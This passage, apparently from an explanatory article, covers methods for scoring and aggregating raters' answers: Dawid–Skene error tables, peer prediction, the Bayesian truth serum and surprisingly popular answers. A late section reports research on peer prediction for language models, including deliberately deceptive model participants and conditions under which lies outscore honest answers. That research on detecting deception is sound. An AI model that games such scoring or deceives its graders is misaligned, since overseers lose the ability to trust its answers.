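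Easy items can also measure carelessness. If a rater agrees with 90% of obviously true claims and rejects 90% of obviously false ones, their flip rate is about 10%, and the opening formula can correct their other answers. This assumes that the rater is no more careless on difficult items. *VGGSounder* (2025), a project that labels sounds and images in videos, includes items whose answers are known. It fixes those answers in the Dawid–Skene model and uses each rater's mistakes on them as the starting point for that rater's error table.

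The wavering rater's and the careless expert's answers are equally weak evidence, so researchers who only need the probability that the hard claim is true can ignore the difference between the two raters. The difference matters if the researchers want to know what each rater believes, or which would do better with more time or pay.

### When disagreement is not error

The Dawid–Skene model treats every disagreement as a mistake by somebody. Suppose 100 raters split 60 to 40 over whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable, and the model estimates that each of them is right 60% of the time. The 20 extra votes multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, so the model gives the majority answer a probability close to 1. That is correct if there is one true answer and the errors are independent. If 40% of people have a different standard, that probability doesn't reflect their view.

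Kohli found this effect in two datasets of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. The Dawid–Skene model assigned a label with more than 99% certainty to 92% of conversations in one dataset and 98% in the other. It estimated that raters recognised unsafe conversations 78–83% of the time but safe ones only 50–61%, in effect attributing the minority's judgments to incompetence.

In the more complete dataset, Kohli compared labels based on ten votes with the full set of more than 100 ratings per conversation. Uncertainty in the plain vote shares correlated at 0.63 with people's disagreement, compared with 0.23 for the Dawid–Skene labels. Kohli acknowledges that this test favours vote shares, because the standard is itself a vote share. The result shows that the Dawid–Skene model loses information about disagreement, not that the majority was wrong about safety.

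The choice of model should therefore depend on the question. Error tables suit questions that have one right answer and on which different people make different mistakes, such as which digit someone wrote. For matters of taste or policy, a project can use easy items to measure how often raters carelessly flip their answers, then correct the vote share. That would raise a 74% share to 80% and preserve the views of the other 20%.

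## Scoring raters against one another: peer prediction

Error tables compare raters' answers with one another after the work is done. Peer prediction uses similar comparisons to pay raters, so that they gain by answering honestly even if nobody ever learns the right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) for product reviews and for panels that judge papers and proposals. Each rater gives only a simple report, such as yes or no. The system uses that report to calculate the probability that a second rater will say yes. Once the second rater has answered, a proper scoring rule scores this probability against the answer, and the score determines the first rater's payment.

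Suppose raters judge whether comments are offensive. In past data, when one rater says yes, another says yes 70% of the time, and when one says no, another says yes 40% of the time. With the logarithmic score (higher is better), a rater who reports yes receives ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the peer says yes and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if the peer says no. A rater who thinks the comment is offensive therefore expects 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61 from reporting yes, and 0.7 × ln 0.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = −0.79 from reporting no.

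| The rater's honest view | Expected score for reporting yes | Expected score for reporting no |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | −0.61 | −0.79 |
| Not offensive | −0.87 | −0.67 |

In both rows, the rater expects a higher score from answering honestly, if the peer is also honest and the rater agrees with the system's probabilities. The rater never states a number. Adding a constant to every score makes the payments positive without changing the incentives.

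Paying raters only for agreement can fail. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a rater has had a bad experience with a product, but most products are good enough that the next rater still has a 54% chance of a good experience. Paying for agreement would encourage the unhappy rater to report a good experience. Under the logarithmic score, the rater does better by reporting honestly (−0.69 against −0.75), because the system already accounts for good experiences being common.

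The payments must also make it worthwhile to read the comment. In the offensive-comment example, 57% of all answers are yes, so a rater who reads nothing does best by always saying yes, which earns an average score of −0.72. Reading and answering honestly raises the average to −0.64. If the rater values the effort of reading at five cents, each point must be worth at least 61 cents to make up for it. At that rate, the payment for a single comment varies by up to 52 cents depending on what one peer says. Averaging the scores from several peers reduces this variation.

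### When everyone says yes

Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by changing their behaviour alone, but there are others. If all the other raters say yes to every comment, a rater scores −0.36 for saying yes and −0.92 for saying no, regardless of the comment. So everyone saying yes is also an equilibrium, and it gives each rater a higher score than the honest average of −0.64. Everyone saying no gives −0.51, which is also higher.

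Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, and sending suspicious cases to an outside expert. They also show how to make raters fund one another's payments, so that the group as a whole can't profit from colluding. Later mechanisms change the score itself. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes one called correlated agreement, which needs raters to answer several questions. A rater gains a point for matching a peer's answer to the same question and loses a point for matching the peer's answer to a different question. Two raters who always say yes match both times and score zero. Honest raters in the example match 66% of the time on the same comment and 51% on different ones, for an average score of 0.15.

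This removes the reward for giving every comment the same answer, but raters can still coordinate on something easier to judge than offensiveness. Suppose they all say yes only to comments longer than 100 words, and half the comments are that long. They always agree on the same comment and agree half the time on different ones, so their average score is 0.5, more than three times the honest score.

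### Asking what other people will say

Miller and colleagues' method requires the system to know how raters' answers are related. The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, replaces that knowledge with a second question. Raters give their own answer and predict what percentage of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of its predicted shares).

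A separate score rewards accurate predictions. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted therefore earn points.

Suppose people who find a comment offensive predict 70% yes answers, people who don't predict 40%, and 70% in fact say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is 59% for yes and 37% for no. A yes scores ln(0.70/0.59) = 0.17 and a no loses 0.21. The raters who said no had no reason to expect this loss, because if 40% had said yes, as they predicted, a no would have gained 0.28 and a yes would have lost 0.22. Each rater believes that the others underestimate how common the rater's own view is, and so expects to score higher by answering honestly.

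In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the payments by asking people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so the researchers could detect false claims. Some people received truth-serum payments, some received extra money for every item they claimed to recognise (10 cents in the first experiment and 25 in the second), and some received both.

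| Items recognised | Neither | Paid per claim | Truth serum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (133 people), real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| First experiment, invented items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment (117 people), real items | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |
| Second experiment, invented items | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum reduced false claims even when lying paid, and barely changed answers about real items. Some of the effect may come from telling people that honesty would pay. In a third experiment, 27 people saw what they earned after each item but received no explanation of the payments. They claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 13% for people who received the explanation and 24% for people without truth-serum payments. Their false claims also became rarer as the survey went on, so they probably learned from the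 payments.

The extra question asks raters for a percentage on every item, which undoes much of the advantage of a simple judgment. Weaver and Prelec don't report how long the question took to answer. In their first experiment, people in the truth-serum groups spent 14% longer on the survey than the others, but everyone answered the prediction question, so the difference probably reflects extra care. A project could ask only some raters for predictions and use those predictions to score the rest. The third experiment did something similar by using scores from the second.

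### The answer that is more popular than expected

The same two questions can also help find the right answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, which Prelec published with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy in 2017, proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted. One test question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but only a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly, according to McCoy, quoted in RetailWire.

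McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, compares this question with one about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina. In a simplified model, the two questions have identical votes and confidence levels. The predictions in the table follow from that model by Bayes' rule.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
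| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

People who know that Harrisburg is the capital expect most others to get the question wrong, so even the no voters predict a large yes vote. The actual yes vote is smaller than predicted, which points to "no" as the right answer.

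Even a developer who recovered every belief in this example perfectly couldn't tell from those beliefs that the answer to one question is yes and the answer to the other is no. The mean belief in "yes" is exactly 50% for both questions, and each person's belief follows correctly from what they know. McCoy proves that any method based only on votes and confidence can fail in this way.

McCoy's tests covered state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and art prices. According to MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, choosing the surprisingly popular answer reduced errors by 21.3% compared with majority voting and by 24.2% compared with weighting votes by confidence. PsyPost reports a 48% reduction on 50 questions about state capitals, where a widespread mistake is often predictable. In the art study, people judged whether each work had sold for more than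 $30,000. Individuals tended to guess too low, and majority voting made this bias worse, but the surprisingly popular answers removed it.

The method requires participants to know something about what others think. The economist Aurélien Baillon points out in the MIT News article that if participants have no idea how others will vote and predict an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer. The basic method also chooses an answer but doesn't estimate the probability that it is correct.

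### Raters who want a bonus, not points

Most peer-prediction theorems assume that raters want the highest average score. Many projects instead pay a bonus for scores above a cut-off, which can make dishonesty the better strategy. This can happen with the peer truth serum, a different mechanism from Prelec's that pays more for agreeing on a rare answer. Each match earns 1 divided by the answer's frequency, so in the offensive-comment example a match on yes earns 1.75 points and a match on no earns 2.33. Honest raters average 1.3 points per comment, and raters who always say no average 1.0. But if a rater judges one comment and needs two points for a bonus, only a match on no is enough. An honest rater then has a 26% chance of getting the bonus, compared with 43% for a rater who always says no.

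Zhang and colleagues therefore look for mechanisms in which honesty is "stochastically dominant", meaning that if others are honest, an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. Honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who prefers more points to fewer, whether they want money, a bonus or a grade.

A simple way to achieve this is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as Miller and colleagues had already suggested for raters who dislike risk. If 2.33 points become a certain win and 1.75 points a 75% chance, the honest rater wins 56% of the time and the rater who always answers no wins 43% of the time. But the lottery adds luck, which makes the result a less precise measure of how carefully someone worked. Zhang and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by dividing the questions into groups, holding a separate lottery for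 each group, and averaging the results.

They also propose enforced agreement, a mechanism for yes-or-no questions that fixes the number of yes answers in advance. If the target is 50 out of 100 and a rater says yes 70 times, the system changes 20 randomly chosen yes answers to no before counting matches with a peer. A rater who says yes to everything therefore ends up with yes on a random half of the questions, and those answers match the peer's only by chance. The guarantee requires that a peer is more likely to say yes when the rater's honest answer is yes. In their tests, scores from this mechanism usually responded more strongly to effort, relative to luck, than scores from the other stochastically dominant mechanisms, even with a target of half yes and half no. With more than two possible answers, the mechanism loses the stronger guarantee.

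### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of people. Several models answer the same question at length. Another model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one participant's exact answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the later estimate to the earlier one. If the second participant's answer makes the first's four times as probable, the score is ln 4, or 1.39. An answer that everyone always gives scores zero once the expert has learned to expect it.

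In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores, without using an answer key. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly. Only one of the four participants that supplied answers was told to deceive, so most of the peers were honest.

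Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can solve the question alone, while a weak one depends on the answer it is shown and so reveals whether that answer was informative. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, peer-prediction scores correlated at 0.19 with whether an answer was correct. With a 7-billion-parameter expert the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher, whereas direct grading by a model of that size had a correlation of 0.24. Averaged over whole subjects, the scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

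The method can also reward lies. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues also found that small experts could detect deception among six models from different families, half of them honest, so the method doesn't depend entirely on an honest majority.

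Their new theorem addresses a standard objection to peer prediction, which is that participants may not share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. It assumes that every participant's and expert's prior is an independent draw from the same population of priors, and that these priors don't differ too much. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and enough experts. The required number of each is

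(16*K*/*ε*) × ln(*K*/*ε* + *a*/*δ*),

where *ε* is the most that anyone can gain by lying, *a* is the number of possible answers, *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails, and *K* measures how strongly answers are related and how much priors differ. In the offensive-comment example, *K* is about 1 if priors can differ by a factor of two. Limiting the gain from lying to 0.01 points with 95% confidence would take about 7,900 participants and as many experts. The proof uses a standard inequality and refers to a term with *ε*² in place of *ε*, which would make the requirement larger still. The experiments used a handful of each, so their results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

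### Whose belief is it?

Peer prediction gives raters a reason to report their simple judgment honestly, but the probability attached to that judgment comes from the system's model. In the offensive-comment example, the system assigns everyone who says yes a 70% belief that a peer will agree. Suppose half of these raters actually believe 90% and the other half 50%. The 70% is then calibrated for the group as a whole but 20 points off for each rater. Weaver and Prelec note that predictions do vary considerably among people who give the same answer, although the theory behind the truth serum implies that they should be identical.

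The scores also give some of these raters a reason to lie. With implied probabilities of 70% and 40%, saying yes has a higher expected score only if the rater thinks a peer is more than about 55% likely to say yes. A rater who finds the comment offensive but thinks a peer is equally likely to say yes or no expects −0.78 from answering honestly and −0.71 from saying no. In effect, raters who maximize their expected score report whether they think the peer's chance of saying yes is above a threshold they never see. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters report their prior beliefs before they see the item. That would restore the incentive to be honest, but raters would then have to give the numbers that the method was meant to avoid.

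The same problem can discourage a rater from reporting an error that others miss. If an AI answer contains a persuasive mistake and the rater expects 90% of peers to call it correct, agreeing with them earns −0.44 on average, while telling the truth earns −0.88. Under the Bayesian truth serum, the rater can gain by being honest. If 10% of people say the answer is wrong and the typical prediction was that 5% would, saying so earns ln 2, or 0.69. But paying for honesty cannot correct a mistake that people sincerely believe. Among people who received truth-serum payments, 54% still claimed to recognise the invented grammatical term "interjunction", presumably because they confused it with "interjection".

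A system can learn more about individual beliefs if it lets raters choose among more than two reports. Miller and colleagues prove that this works when there are two kinds of item, such as offensive and harmless, and stronger evidence always makes one kind more likely. With four grades divided at 25%, 50% and 75%, the system can set the scores so that raters do best by choosing the grade that contains their probability that the comment is offensive. Each rater then answers three threshold questions at once, and the system doesn't need the true outcome. The proof assumes that raters share the system's prior, and Miller and colleagues leave open whether it extends to more than two kinds of item.

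Most of the human experiments described here used quizzes or surveys, and none paid people by peer prediction to label training data or compare AI answers. A labelling project could test the four grades on comments that a panel of moderators has already judged. If the grades reflect raters' beliefs as the theory predicts, the panel should have found violations in fewer than a quarter of the comments in the lowest grade and more than three-quarters of those in the highest.
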